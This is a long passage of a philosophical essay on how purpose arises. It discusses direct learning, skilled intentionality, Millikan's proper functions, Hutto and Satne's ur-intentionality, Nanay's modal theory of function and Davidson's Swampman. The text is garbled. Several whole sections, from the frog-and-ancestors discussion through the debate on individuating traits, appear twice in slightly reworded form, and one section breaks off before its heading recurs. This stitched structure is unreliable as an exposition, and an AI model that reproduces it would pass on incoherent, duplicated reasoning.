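David Jacobs and Claire Michaels turned this idea into a general theory, direct learning, in 2007. They proposed that the variables a learner might use, together with combinations of them, form a continuous space, and that learning is movement through it. *Direct Learning (Jacobs & Michaels, 2007)* (2017), a summary of their paper, gives an example in which people watch a stick figure pulling and judge its peak force. They could rely on the greatest velocity of the figure's centre of mass, on its greatest displacement, or on a mixture:

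*E* = cos(φ) × velocity + sin(φ) × displacement.

When φ is 0, *E* is just velocity, and someone who relies on it will get at most about 75% of the judgments right. When φ is 1.57, *E* is just displacement, and relying on it is no better than guessing. The best value of φ is about 0.5, which gives velocity a weight of 0.88 and displacement a weight of 0.48. So displacement is useless by itself but improves the judgments when combined with velocity.

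The theory also has to explain why learners move towards the better variables. Jacobs and Michaels assume, "most boldly", that the environment contains detectable information about how to improve, which they call information for learning. According to *Perceptual information supports transfer of learning in coordinated rhythmic movement*, this information specifies how well the learner's present variable is working and in which direction she should move. One can picture an arrow at every point in the space, pointing towards the best variable and growing longer with distance from it.

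*A Test of Direct Learning (Michaels et al, 2008)* (2017) points out that Jacobs and Michaels had only reanalysed earlier experiments when they proposed the theory. New experiments followed, including one on balancing a pole. In *The learning of visually guided action*, Jacobs, Vaz and Michaels (2012) had 14 college students move a cart along a line to keep the pole attached to it upright. The students had up to 150 attempts to balance the pole for 30 seconds on three out of five successive trials. The pole itself provided feedback, because it soon fell over if a student responded badly.

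The researchers wanted to know what the students were responding to. Two obvious candidates are the pole's angle and its angular velocity, the rate at which the angle is changing. Velocity is the first derivative of angle, and there are also fractional derivatives that lie between the two. If a pole sways regularly, its velocity runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of its angle, and the half-derivative runs an eighth of a cycle ahead, which is a quarter of a second for a sway that takes two seconds. A student who responds to the half-derivative of such a sway is in effect responding to where the pole will be a quarter of a second later, which makes up for the time her hand takes to react to what she sees.

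Jacobs and colleagues found that a student's location in this space of derivatives predicted well how she pushed the cart from moment to moment. The locations varied systematically with both success and learning. This is good evidence that practice changes what people respond to, though 14 students is a small group. It is weaker evidence about what caused the change, because the students may have detected information for learning, or they may have tried various ways of responding and kept those that held the pole up for longer.

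### Getting better at what?

The experimenters gave every student a goal before the student touched the cart. This is fine in an experiment on skill, but Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno's general account of how a target arises also begins with a goal. They say that "organisms have a goal to satisfy". The organisms then try out different variables to satisfy it efficiently, and establish the target as they move to more specific variables. If establishing a target is how an organism comes to have a purpose, the account should not start with an organism that already has a goal.

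Perhaps Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno mean different things by "goal" and "target". The goal might be to catch something, and the target might be the particular object that perception singles out. This reading would remove the circle but leave most of the original question unanswered, because they gloss ur-intentionality as goal-directedness, so an organism with a goal already has what they set out to explain.

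The novice's mistakes raise the same problem. On the ecological account, someone who relies on noise or shadows may fail to catch the ball. But she fails only if she was trying to catch it, as the example of the man leaning on the light switch showed. So the ball was already her target when she relied on shadows, and switching to tau changed only her cue, much as the toolmaker might find good stones by colour or by feel.

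Direct learning can rank cues as better or worse only if the goal stays fixed. In the pulling example, the best value of φ is about 0.5 because the task is to judge force. If the task were to judge how far the figure moved, with the same display and variables, the best value would be 1.57, and someone who started at 0.5 would have to move in the opposite direction. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes the arrows as representing discrepancies between a learner's judgments or actions and the feedback, and what counts as a discrepancy depends on what she is supposed to judge or do.

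We also cannot infer the novice's goal from the variable she settles on. As Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno say, tau serves both for intercepting an object and for avoiding a collision. A child learning to catch snowballs and a child learning to dodge them could both start by attending to optical size and end by attending to tau. Their attention would have had the same education even though their goals were opposite.

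So the theory, as they apply it, explains how an agent gets better at reaching a target she already has, but not how she came to have one. This answers part of Tinbergen's question about development.

### Taking the goal out of the learner

Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno could reply that they never meant to start from nothing. They accept that organisms inherit biological functions, and they want to explain how an individual uses them. They mention the psychologist Edward Reed's theory of action systems, which include systems for orienting the body, investigating the surroundings and moving about. An animal born with these has something to do before it has learned anything. This position is consistent, but it makes evolution the source of the animal's first purposes, as Hutto and Satne already held.

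They could also point out that direct learning allows goals to change. Jacobs and Michaels distinguish three kinds of learning. In the education of intention, the learner comes to attempt something different. In the education of attention, she comes to use a different variable for a given intention. In calibration, she adjusts how strongly she acts on a given variable. The judgments of force and the pole balancing both hold the task constant, so they illustrate the education of attention, with some calibration, rather than the education of intention, which seems to be what the philosophers need. Saying that intentions change as expertise grows also doesn't explain where the novice's first intention came from.

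Their best defence is to stop describing the learner as having a goal at the outset.

Suppose a monkey idly pushes the cart, and a raisin drops into its cage whenever the pole has stayed up for three seconds. At first the monkey isn't trying to do anything to the pole. But some ways of pushing happen to suit the pole's motion, and these bring more raisins and become more frequent. The monkey moves through the space of variables until it balances the pole, and we can describe every step without saying that it was already trying to do so.

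On this version, an "error" is just a way of pushing that brings fewer raisins. The arrows in the space also depend on the raisins. If a raisin had dropped whenever the pole fell, the arrows would have led the monkey towards the way of pushing that brings a pole down fastest.

This fits a remark in *Direct Learning (Jacobs & Michaels, 2007)* that the theory could drive a system towards a new goal without the system having to "know" the goal. A system that doesn't have to know its goal may still have one, and the students in the experiment had one whether or not they could have said how they met it. The monkey begins without the goal of balancing the pole, so its case isn't circular. But its purpose now comes from the effects of its earlier pushing, as the cat's did from its earlier actions in the puzzle box. Direct learning describes in much finer detail what those effects changed, namely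 the variable that controls the pushing. It doesn't add another source of purpose or explain why raisins matter to the monkey.

Segundo-Ortin and colleagues report Myin's own account of how perception becomes attuned, in which an organism's successful interactions leave it with patterns of sensitivity and reaction to similar things. This account also avoids circularity only if "successful" refers to the effects of those interactions, as in the prior-effect version, and not to aims the interactions already had.

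### What makes a grip optimal

Hutto and Myin's phrase "optimal grip" suggests that an agent might be drawn towards doing better without having a goal in mind. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) develop this idea as an alternative to ur-intentionality. They define skilled intentionality as an individual's selective openness and responsiveness to affordances, or possibilities for action.

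They describe a girl learning to ride a bicycle. She already knew that people can ride bicycles, but only practice makes it possible for her. Once she can ride, she doesn't think about each bodily adjustment, and she would probably fall off if she did. She experiences the bicycle and the road as drawing the movements from her. When she deviates from what the situation demands, she senses it immediately and corrects herself, which improves her grip on the situation. That grip can be adequate or inadequate, but not true or false.

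This gives her riding a standard without requiring her to represent a goal mentally. But what the situation demands depends on what she is doing. She has to correct a lean to the left on a straight path, but she needs that lean when turning left. So we can't tell which grip is better from the bicycle's angle alone. We also have to know where she is going, even if she isn't thinking about it.

Kiverstein and Rietveld trace such standards to the form of life of each kind of animal, a set of fairly stable patterns of activity that reflect the animal's needs and concerns. At the most basic level, these relate to its drive to maintain itself and resist disorder, but animals, and especially people, care about more than survival. Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that a naturalistic account of skilled intentionality has to include what the animal cares about.

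So they do cite a prior concern. If caring about something already involves aiming at it, then purpose explains what makes a grip optimal, and an optimal grip can't explain purpose. This need not worry Kiverstein and Rietveld, who want to describe how skilled agents relate to their surroundings and don't claim to derive caring from anything simpler. It matters more for Hutto and Myin, who use "optimal grip" to explain how learning sets new norms. If they reply that an optimal grip is simply whatever selection by consequences produces, they must count the overtrained rat as having one, even though it keeps pressing for pellets it will not eat.

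Needs may be a better starting point than concerns, because an animal can need something without aiming at it. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it and dislikes fruit. Needs won't explain why the girl is turning left, but they might explain the simpler case that Kiverstein and Rietveld take from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. A tick hangs motionless from a branch until it smells butyric acid, which is found on mammals' skin. It lets go, lands on the animal below, runs about in the fur until it detects warmth, and burrows in. A tick presumably has no chance to practise this, so its own learning can't explain why the drop is an attempt to reach a mammal. The remaining possible explanations are its ancestry and the fact that it will starve if it never feeds.

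## A frog snapping at flies and the appeal to ancestors

Philosophers who explain purpose by ancestry have mostly used a frog as their example. When something small and dark moves past, a frog flicks out its tongue and often swallows a fly. Suppose a young frog snaps at a fly for the first time and misses. We would say it tried to catch the fly and failed. The frog has no earlier snaps that could have set the standard by which it failed, so a historical account has to look to its ancestors.

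Some of those ancestors had nervous systems that made them snap at small moving things. Snapping brought in food, frogs that ate more left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the same kind of nervous system. In a hypothetical pond, 1% of the frogs snap while the rest wait for food to bump into them. Each frog behaves as its parents did, and a snapper leaves 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that a frog that waits leaves. The ratio of snappers to other frogs then grows by a tenth each generation. Snappers make up 54% of the pond after 50 generations and over 99% after 100. If snapping brought in no food and made no other difference, they would stay at about 1%.

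So the frogs in the pond now snap partly because snapping used to bring in food, as the prior-effect version requires. The calculation assumes that some frogs happen to snap, that snapping fairly reliably brings in food, and that offspring inherit the tendency to snap. It would give the same result if the first snaps had been twitches.

Sober's choir example raises a doubt about this. Selection explains why most frogs in the pond snap, but this particular frog snaps because of the genes it got from its parents. The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection also affects which genes there are to inherit. A good snap needs many parts, including a sticky tongue and neurons that respond to movement, and these arose one after another. Suppose the next improvement is a mutation that occurs once in a million births and helps only frogs that already have the previous one. If 100 such frogs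 are born in each generation, the improvement will take about 10,000 generations to appear, but if selection has raised their number to 100,000, it will take about ten. Sober can still say that each frog got its wiring from its parents. But the historical account is meant to explain why there are any frogs wired like this, and without selection there would probably be none.

### Proper functions

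Millikan's theory of proper functions, which she published in 1984, makes this kind of explanation precise. Simplified a little, it has three steps.

It begins with copying. In her sense, one thing is a copy of another if it resembles the other in some respect and would have been different in that respect if the other had been. Genes, for example, are copies of earlier genes. Things linked by copying form a family.

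A frog's tongue is not a copy of its mother's, since cutting the tip off hers would not shorten her offspring's. Genes build tongues, so Millikan also puts things in the same family if related genes produced them and those genes have the function of producing such things. This rule uses the idea of function recursively, just as we can define a descendant of Genghis Khan as a child of his or a child of one of his descendants. The base case is the families of genes, because we can trace how genes were copied without knowing what anything is for.

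Finally, she defines function. A member of a family has the proper function of doing F if:

1. earlier members of the family did F;
2. they did it partly because of a feature typical of the family, and things with that feature did F more often than things without it; and
3. this difference helps to explain why the present member exists.

In the frog's case, the family consists of mechanisms connecting frogs' eyes to their tongues. The feature is sensitivity to small moving things, and F is getting food into the frog. Mechanisms with this feature got more food into frogs than those without it, which is partly why today's frog has a mechanism with this feature.

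So a thing can have a function that it rarely or never performs. Most sperm, to use Millikan's example, never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that managed it are the reason there are more sperm. If a frog is born with a tongue too stiff to move, the tongue is still for catching food. In *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), Millikan argues that definitions of function that leave out history deal badly with things that cannot do what they are for.

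### Keeping the function and dropping the content

A signal in the frog's brain triggers the snap. The snap can feed the frog in the way that snaps fed its ancestors only if there is food where the tongue lands. Millikan concludes that the signal represents food as being there, and is therefore false when the frog snaps at a lead pellet. Neander also grounds content in function, though Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander restricts her theory to simple cognition that doesn't involve concepts.

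Teleosemiotics accepts Millikan's argument but not her conclusion about content. Hutto and Myin agree that the frog succeeds because its states correspond to states of its surroundings, but they think that calling the signal true when this correspondence holds adds nothing to the explanation. They also point out that content fixed by history does not cause anything. It might help explain why frogs have this mechanism, but not how the mechanism moves the tongue.

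The same is true of a target fixed by history. If a different history had produced exactly the same nerves, the tongue would move in the same way. So this second point gives radical enactivists no advantage over Millikan. It doesn't count against them either, as long as they cite the target only to say what the snap is for and use physiology to explain what causes it.

In *Being clear on content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) thinks radical enactivists deny content to too many states. He accepts that there is directedness without content, but thinks that some states between a simple response and a belief represent something, such as the map of its surroundings in a rat's hippocampus. He sees no reason why theories like Millikan's shouldn't explain the origins of those states too. He admits that his objection doesn't work against someone who denies that brains contain such representations. Who is right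 about the map hardly matters to the question of circularity, since both sides get their standard of success from the same history of selection.

A snap with a function but no content may be no more than a reflex, since a blink also has a function. Hutto and Myin say it would be disastrous for them if ur-intentionality were just stimulus and response. They reply, following Fulda, that a living agent can adapt to its circumstances without representing them. They may be right, but a frog isn't the best example. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported in their 1959 study of the frog's eye that a frog will starve while surrounded by food that doesn't move. A history of selection gives the frog's snap a standard of success, however rigid the frog is. If purposive behaviour also has to be flexible, the flexibility must come from something other than that history.

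The history also doesn't settle whether the target is a fly, food or a small dark moving thing, which is the same problem as with the white stones. According to *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands goes further, arguing that any relation a frog has to a fly, it has in precisely the same way to the fly's undetached parts, so we can't specify its target without a mode of presentation. We can separate a stone's colour from its grain by staining it with soot, but we can't separate catching a fly from catching its parts. One possible reply is that the frog has no use for the distinction, and that its target isn't specific enough to include it.

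### Did the ancestors have targets?

In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) use evolution to explain ur-intentionality. They write that we can learn from biology what the ancestors of a device "did, in fact, target", and that ur-intentionality results from "the targeted directedness of past organisms".

Taken literally, this is the prior-purpose version. Today's frog targets flies because earlier frogs did, and they did because still earlier frogs did. If Hutto and Satne mean this to explain how anything comes to have a target, Zipoli Caiani's charge of circularity fully applies to them.

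But "target" may mean only what the ancestors' snaps actually caught, which let them eat and breed. Hutto and Satne need this prior-effect version. Suppose the frogs in one ancient pond aim at flies, while those in another shoot out their tongues by reflex, with no aim. If the frogs in both ponds catch the same flies, they leave the same number of offspring with the same nervous systems. Selection would have the same results without the ancestors' aims, so the aims can't explain those results.

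Their other remarks mostly fit this reading. The same article proposes to explain ur-intentionality by "the selective pressures that will have operated on ancestor organisms", and selective pressures work through effects. *Behaviourism Redux*, a commentary on the article, quotes the manuscript as using natural selection and learning to explain why "certain organisms are responsive to a selective range of worldly items". Kiverstein and Rietveld highlight the claim that inheritance and learning leave an animal "set up to be set off" by features of its environment. An animal can be set up by what its ancestors caught, whether or not they were trying to catch it.

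So Hutto and Satne chose their words badly, but the theory behind them isn't circular. What they wrote is true of recent ancestors. The frog's grandmother did target flies, because her own ancestors' snaps had fed them. Her targeting helps explain how her granddaughter came to target flies, but not how targeting began.

The first frog to snap usefully had no target for its snap. It caught a fly, which helped it leave offspring that also snapped. A critic could object that this frog was already looking for food, so purpose was there from the start. Perhaps it was, but then we can ask the same question about looking for food, and go back to animals that came across food by drifting into it. Before there were organisms, some molecules presumably produced more copies than others because of their shape, though they weren't trying to. A chain of purposes through ancestors can therefore end in something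 that had no purpose, provided that only effects have to be handed down.

### What makes two tongues the same kind of thing?

On the prior-effect version, a behaviour has a goal because of what earlier behaviour *of the same type* did. The words "of the same type" lead to a second dispute about circularity. In *A Modal Theory of Function*, Nanay (2010) argues that historical theories of function can't explain what makes two organs belong to the same type without using the notion of function. The argument applies equally to snaps.

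Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, sets out the alleged circle: an organ has the function of pumping blood because it is a heart and selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but it is a heart because it has that function.

Nanay considers two ways of avoiding this. The first is to classify organs by their shape or structure, but hearts look very different across species, and a malformed heart is still a heart even if it doesn't look or work like one.

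The other way is to classify traits by descent. An eagle's wings and an ancient amphibian's forelegs descend from the same ancestral limbs, so on this proposal they belong to one type, and the eagle's wings would have the function of crawling. We could count only recent relatives, but then we have to say how recent. The eagle's eyes and the amphibian's eyes seem to be of the same type, although their common ancestor is just as old as that of the limbs. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing but began to favour forelimbs for something new. So what counts as "recent" depends on what selection favoured the trait for. On the historical theory, that is the trait's function, so the account is still circular.

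Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012). Organs form lineages running from parents to offspring, and we can divide a lineage according to what selection was favouring at each stage. When selection shifts from favouring forelimbs for crawling to favouring them for flying, their function changes from crawling to flying and they become a new type, wings. Selection determines both the function and the type, so we don't have to use either to define the other.

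This seems to me the right answer to the problem about "recent".

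## A frog snapping at flies and the appeal to ancestors

Philosophers who explain purpose by ancestry have mostly discussed a frog rather than a tick. When something small and dark moves past, a frog flicks out its tongue and often swallows a fly. Suppose a young frog snaps at a fly for the first time and misses. We would say it tried to catch the fly and failed. The frog has no earlier snaps that could set the standard it failed to meet, so a historical account has to appeal to its ancestors.

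Some of those ancestors had nervous systems that made them snap at small moving things. Snapping brought in food, frogs that ate more left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the same kind of nervous system. In a hypothetical pond, 1% of the frogs snap and the rest wait for food to bump into them. Each frog behaves as its parents did, and a snapper leaves 10% more surviving offspring than a frog that waits. The ratio of snappers to other frogs grows by 10% each generation, so snappers make up 54% of the frogs after 50 generations and over 99% after 100. If snapping brought in no food and made no other difference, they would stay at about 1%.

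So the frogs in the pond now snap partly because snapping used to bring in food, as the prior-effect version requires. The calculation requires that some frogs happen to snap, that snapping fairly reliably brings in food, and that the tendency to snap is inherited. The result would be the same if the first snaps had been twitches.

Sober's example of the choir raises a doubt about this. Selection explains why most frogs in the pond snap, but this particular frog snaps because of the genes it got from its parents. The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection also affects which genes there are to inherit. A good snap needs many parts, including a sticky tongue and neurons that respond to movement, and these arose one after another. Suppose the next improvement is a mutation that occurs once in a million births and helps only frogs that already have the previous improvement. If the pond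 produces 100 such frogs per generation, the mutation will take about 10,000 generations to appear. If selection has raised their number to 100,000, it will take about ten. Sober can still say that each frog owes its wiring to its parents. But the historical account is meant to explain why there are any frogs wired like this, and without selection there would probably be none.

### Proper functions

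Millikan's theory of proper functions, which she published in 1984, makes this kind of explanation precise. Simplified a little, it has three steps.

It begins with copying. In her sense, one thing is a copy of another if it resembles the original in some respect and would have been different in that respect if the original had been different. Genes, for example, are copies of earlier genes. Things linked by copying form a family.

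A frog's tongue is built by its genes, not copied from its mother's tongue, since cutting the tip off hers would not shorten her offspring's. Millikan therefore also puts things in the same family if related genes produced them and producing such things is the function of those genes. This definition uses the notion of function recursively, not circularly, much as we can define a descendant of Genghis Khan as a child of his or a child of one of his descendants. The families of genes are the base case, because we can trace how genes were copied without knowing what anything is for.

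Finally, she defines function. A member of a family has the proper function of doing F if:

1. earlier members of the family did F;
2. they did it partly because of a feature typical of the family, and things with that feature did F more often than things without it; and
3. this difference helps to explain why the present member exists.

In the frog's case, the family consists of mechanisms connecting frogs' eyes to their tongues. The feature is sensitivity to small moving things, and F is getting food into the frog. Mechanisms with this feature got more food into frogs than mechanisms without it, and that is partly why today's frog has a mechanism with the feature.

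So a thing can have a function that it rarely or never performs. Most sperm, to use Millikan's example, never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that managed it are the reason there are more sperm. A frog's tongue is still for catching food even if it has been too stiff to move since birth. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that definitions of function that leave out history deal badly with things that cannot do what they are for.

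### Keeping the function and dropping the content

A signal in the frog's brain triggers the snap. The snap can feed the frog as snaps fed its ancestors only if there is food where the tongue lands. Millikan concludes that the signal represents food as being there and is therefore false when the frog snaps at a lead pellet. Neander also grounds content in function, but she restricts her theory to simple cognition that doesn't involve concepts, as Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*.

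Teleosemiotics accepts Millikan's account except for her conclusion about content. Hutto and Myin agree that the frog succeeds because its states correspond to states of its surroundings, but they think this correspondence explains the success without the further claim that the signal is true when the correspondence holds. They also point out that content fixed by history does not cause anything. It might help to explain why frogs have this mechanism, but not how the mechanism moves the tongue.

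The same is true of a target fixed by history. If a different history had produced identical nerves, the tongue would move in the same way. So this second point gives radical enactivists no advantage over Millikan. It doesn't count against them either, as long as they cite the target to say what the snap is for and use physiology to explain what causes it.

Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, thinks this gives up too much. He accepts that there is directedness without content, but thinks that between simple responses and beliefs there are states that represent something, such as the map of its surroundings in a rat's hippocampus. He sees no reason why theories like Millikan's shouldn't explain the origins of these states too. He admits that his objection has no force against someone who denies that brains contain such representations. This dispute hardly matters for the question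 of circularity, since Millikan and the radical enactivists get their standard of success from the same history of selection.

A snap with a function but no content may be nothing more than a reflex, since a blink also has a function. Hutto and Myin say it would be disastrous for their view if ur-intentionality turned out to be just a stimulus and a response. Following Fulda, they reply that a living agent can adapt to its circumstances without representing them. That may be so, but the frog isn't the best example. In their 1959 study of the frog's eye, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that a frog will starve while surrounded by food that doesn't move. A history of selection gives the frog's snap a standard of success, however rigid its behaviour is. If purposive behaviour also has to be flexible, something other than that history must account for the flexibility.

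The history also doesn't determine whether the target is a fly, food or a small dark moving thing, which is the same problem we had with the white stones. As *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* reports, the philosopher Mark Rowlands goes further and argues that whatever relates a frog to a fly relates it in the same way to the fly's undetached parts, so we can't specify the frog's target without a mode of presentation. We can separate a stone's colour from its grain by staining it with soot, but a frog can't catch a fly without catching its parts. One can reply that the frog has no use for the difference, and that its target isn't specific enough to distinguish the fly from its parts.

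### Did the ancestors have targets?

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, use evolution to explain ur-intentionality. They write that we can learn from biology what the ancestors of a device "did, in fact, target", and that ur-intentionality results from "the targeted directedness of past organisms".

Taken literally, this is the prior-purpose version. Today's frog targets flies because earlier frogs did, and they did so because still earlier frogs did. If Hutto and Satne mean this to explain how anything comes to have a target, Zipoli Caiani's charge of circularity fully applies to them.

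But "target" may mean only what the ancestors caught by snapping, which let them eat and breed. This is the prior-effect version, the one Hutto and Satne need. Suppose the frogs in one ancient pond aim at flies, while those in another shoot out their tongues by reflex, without aiming at anything. If both groups catch the same flies, they leave the same number of offspring with the same nervous systems. Selection would have the same results without the ancestors' aims, so those aims can't explain the results.

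Their other remarks mostly fit this reading. The same article proposes to explain ur-intentionality by "the selective pressures that will have operated on ancestor organisms", and selective pressures work through effects. *Behaviourism Redux*, a commentary on the article, quotes the manuscript as using natural selection and learning to explain why "certain organisms are responsive to a selective range of worldly items". Kiverstein and Rietveld highlight the claim that inheritance and learning leave an animal "set up to be set off" by features of its environment. An animal can be set up in this way by what its ancestors caught, whether or not those ancestors were trying to catch it.

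So Hutto and Satne chose their words badly, but the theory behind those words isn't circular. What they wrote is even true of recent ancestors. The frog's grandmother did target flies, because snapping at them had fed her own ancestors. Her targeting explains her granddaughter's only in the way that one candle's flame explains the next when each candle is lit from the one before.

The first frog to snap usefully had no target for its snap. It got a fly, which helped it leave offspring that snapped too. A critic could object that this frog was already looking for food, so purpose was there from the start. Perhaps, but we can ask the same question about looking for food, and go back to animals that simply drifted into it. Before there were any organisms, some molecules presumably produced more copies than others because of their shape, without trying to copy themselves. A chain of purposes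 going back through ancestors can therefore end in something without a purpose, provided each link depends only on effects.

### What makes two organs the same kind of thing?

On the prior-effect version, a behaviour has a goal because of what earlier behaviour *of the same type* did. This appeal to types raises a second dispute about circularity. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, argues that historical theories of function can't explain what makes two organs of the same type without using the notion of function. The objection is about organs, but it applies equally to snaps.

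Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, sets out the alleged circle: an organ has the function of pumping blood because it is a heart and selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but it is a heart because it has that function.

Nanay considers two ways of avoiding this. One is to classify organs by their shape or structure. But hearts look very different across species, and a malformed heart is still a heart even if it neither looks nor works like one.

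The alternative is to classify traits by descent. An eagle's wings and an ancient amphibian's forelegs belong to the same line of descent, so on this proposal they are of one type, and the eagle's wings would have the function of crawling. We could avoid this by counting only recent relatives, but elapsed time can't determine what counts as recent, because we treat the eagle's eyes and the amphibian's eyes as the same type although just as much time separates them. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection went on favouring eyes for the same thing and began to favour forelimbs for something new. So "recent" depends on what selection favoured the trait for, which is its function on the historical theory, and the account is circular.

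Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012) that organs form lineages running from parents to offspring, and that we can divide a lineage according to what selection was favouring at each stage. Forelimbs have the function of crawling in the stretch where selection favoured them for crawling, and the function of flying in the stretch where it favoured them for flying. The limbs in the first stretch belong to one type, and those in the second are wings. Selection determines both the function and the type, so neither has to define the other.

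This is a good answer to the problem about "recent". Nanay is right that the boundary between forelegs and wings depends on what selection favoured, but it doesn't follow that we need to know the function before we can draw the boundary, because both can depend on selection without either depending on the other.

Nanay (2012), in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context*, objects that we can't trace a trait's lineage without first sorting traits into types. To put a woman's heart in the same lineage as her mother's, we must already have identified one of her mother's organs as a heart.

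Capraru answers that we can build the lineage one generation at a time. A woman's kidneys are on the same lineage as her parents' because they came from developmental machinery she inherited from her parents, which had produced theirs. Her parents' kidneys are linked to her grandparents' in the same way, so hers are on the same lineage as her grandparents' too, and we can repeat this step to go back ten million years. We can describe the machinery chemically, without mentioning what kidneys do. Over millions of years it may change so much that we could recognise it only by its function, but it doesn't change that much between parent and child.

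The reply succeeds for inherited traits once Capraru's addition is included. On its own it is incomplete, because it takes the lineages for granted, and Capraru points out that Neander and Rosenberg had themselves argued that some ways of grouping organs by descent depend on function. Breaking the circle removes one reason for thinking that functions can't be historical, but it doesn't prove that they are.

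One pull on a loop isn't the offspring of another, so the first and last pulls by Thorndike's cat must be linked some other way. The link may be in the cat's brain, where each successful pull strengthened a connection that produced later pulls. We could then count two pulls as the same type if the same connection produced both, without knowing what the pulls were for. This might not help with the man who looks for his glasses in the fridge, since it isn't obvious that the same connection sends him both there and to the drawers.

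### Functions without a past

Nanay's own solution is to define an organ's function without mentioning any other organ. On his modal theory, an organ has the function of doing F if, roughly, doing F would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. That is, the possible situations in which it does F and this helps must be closer to the actual one than any in which it does F without helping. Nanay could use his left foot as a paddle, but in the closest situations where he does, this wouldn't add to his fitness, so paddling isn't its function. He allows that paddling may be a function of the swimmer Michael Phelps's feet.

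On this theory the first useful snap could have a function immediately, so we wouldn't need a base case. Neander and Rosenberg object that the theory also implies that a lactose-intolerant adult has a faulty mechanism for digesting lactose, even though intolerance is normal for someone of his ancestry. Nanay replies that this depends on what we want to explain. If we hold an organ's make-up fixed and imagine different surroundings, it may have a different function than if we hold the surroundings fixed and imagine a different make-up.

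A biologist describing an organ may be able to accept this, but it is a poor basis for a frog's target, because what a frog is after shouldn't depend on who is asking. The stiff tongue is also a problem. If we hold its make-up fixed, it couldn't catch anything in any surroundings, so on this theory catching food isn't its function and it isn't failing at anything. Leahy and Huber (2017), in *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory*, also defend the historical theory and raise two internal problems for Nanay's. The theory in *A Modal Theory of Function* still has one clear advantage, since it can give functions to a creature with no past.

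### Why food reinforces learning

Selection might explain why food reinforces a cat's behaviour, which the puzzle box left open. Suppose that some early animals repeated whatever had been followed by food, while others repeated whatever had been followed by a loud noise. The first group would usually have eaten better and left more descendants. Nobody observed this, and animals were learning long before there were cats, but it is a plausible explanation of the reinforcing effect that Meehl's Martian discovered in sunflower seeds. It also distinguishes the cat from Boorse's leaking hose, because selection never gave hoses a mechanism for repeating what works.

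But no cat's ancestors pulled a wire loop to get out of box A, so selection can't have favoured cats for doing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that defenders of these theories usually take functions to come from natural selection or "some other similar process". We can get from an old function to a new goal in two ways, which sometimes give different results.

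Millikan uses what she calls derived functions to explain how new traits and behaviours can have a purpose. Her example is a chameleon on a background that no chameleon has ever sat on. Its skin takes on a new pattern with no history of its own, but the mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of matching the skin to whatever is underneath. The pattern therefore has the derived function of matching this background. Similarly, if a cat's learning mechanism has the function of producing whatever behaviour brings in food, and in box A that behaviour is pulling the loop, then pulling the loop has the derived function of bringing in food.

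Garson instead extends selection to processes within a lifetime. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is an effect that helped the trait either to be reproduced or to be retained when others like it were not. One of his main examples is competition between connections in the brain, in which some survive and others disappear. He requires the competitors to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances, which excludes things like the hose. The cat's movements arguably meet this condition, since clawing at the bars became rarer as pulling the loop became more common. If so, the pull has a function because of what earlier pulls did for this cat, whatever its ancestors were like.

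Hungry rats will learn to press a lever for saccharin although it doesn't nourish them, and the two views describe this differently. On Millikan's view, if the rat's learning mechanism has the function of finding nourishment, the pressing has the derived function of getting nourishment and fails every time. On a view like Garson's, the rat presses to get something sweet and succeeds. The second description seems to capture better what the rat is after. It also suits the drinker, who is trying to get a drink rather than trying and failing to stay healthy. Millikan's description better explains why sweetness reinforces anything. One can accept both and say that evolution supplies the reinforcers while learning supplies the particular goals.

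That still doesn't give the animal a stake in the outcome. When a honeybee stings a mammal, she usually tears out part of her own body and dies. Selection favoured stinging because it protects the colony, which consists of her relatives, so the sting has a function that does her no good. We can learn from a history of selection which effects helped genes to spread. This is different from what is good or bad for the animal, though the two often coincide.

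### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise anyone, because he had never met anyone, and that he didn't mean anything by the sounds he made.

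Swampman has no ancestors and no past behaviour, so on a historical account his heart has no function and nothing he does has a purpose. Suppose he gets home at dusk and presses the light switch. The bulb has blown, so he replaces it and presses the switch again. If Davidson had done this, we would say he was trying to get some light, but the historical account implies that Swampman wasn't trying to do anything.

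Millikan accepts this. In 1984, before Davidson's article, she described an accidental double of her reader and said it would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. She offers a theoretical definition of function, which says what functions are rather than what people mean by the word, so she doesn't think our surprise at the result counts against it. She later added that human beings form a historical kind. They resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors, so what we learn about some of them usually holds for the rest, whereas Swampman resembles us by luck.

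Neander compared Swampman with a swampcow, an accidental duplicate of a cow. Biologists classify animals by descent, so a swampcow wouldn't be a cow. Its heart also wouldn't have a function in the sense that she thinks physiologists use to tell a healthy heart from a diseased one. If the sciences of the mind rely on the same notion of function, we should expect them to exclude Swampman too.

David Papineau takes such theories to be claims about what beliefs and desires in fact are, like the chemical claim that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition doesn't count against the chemistry, and Papineau thinks the same is true of Swampman, who is also imaginary. He concedes that it would be different if swampmen really existed.

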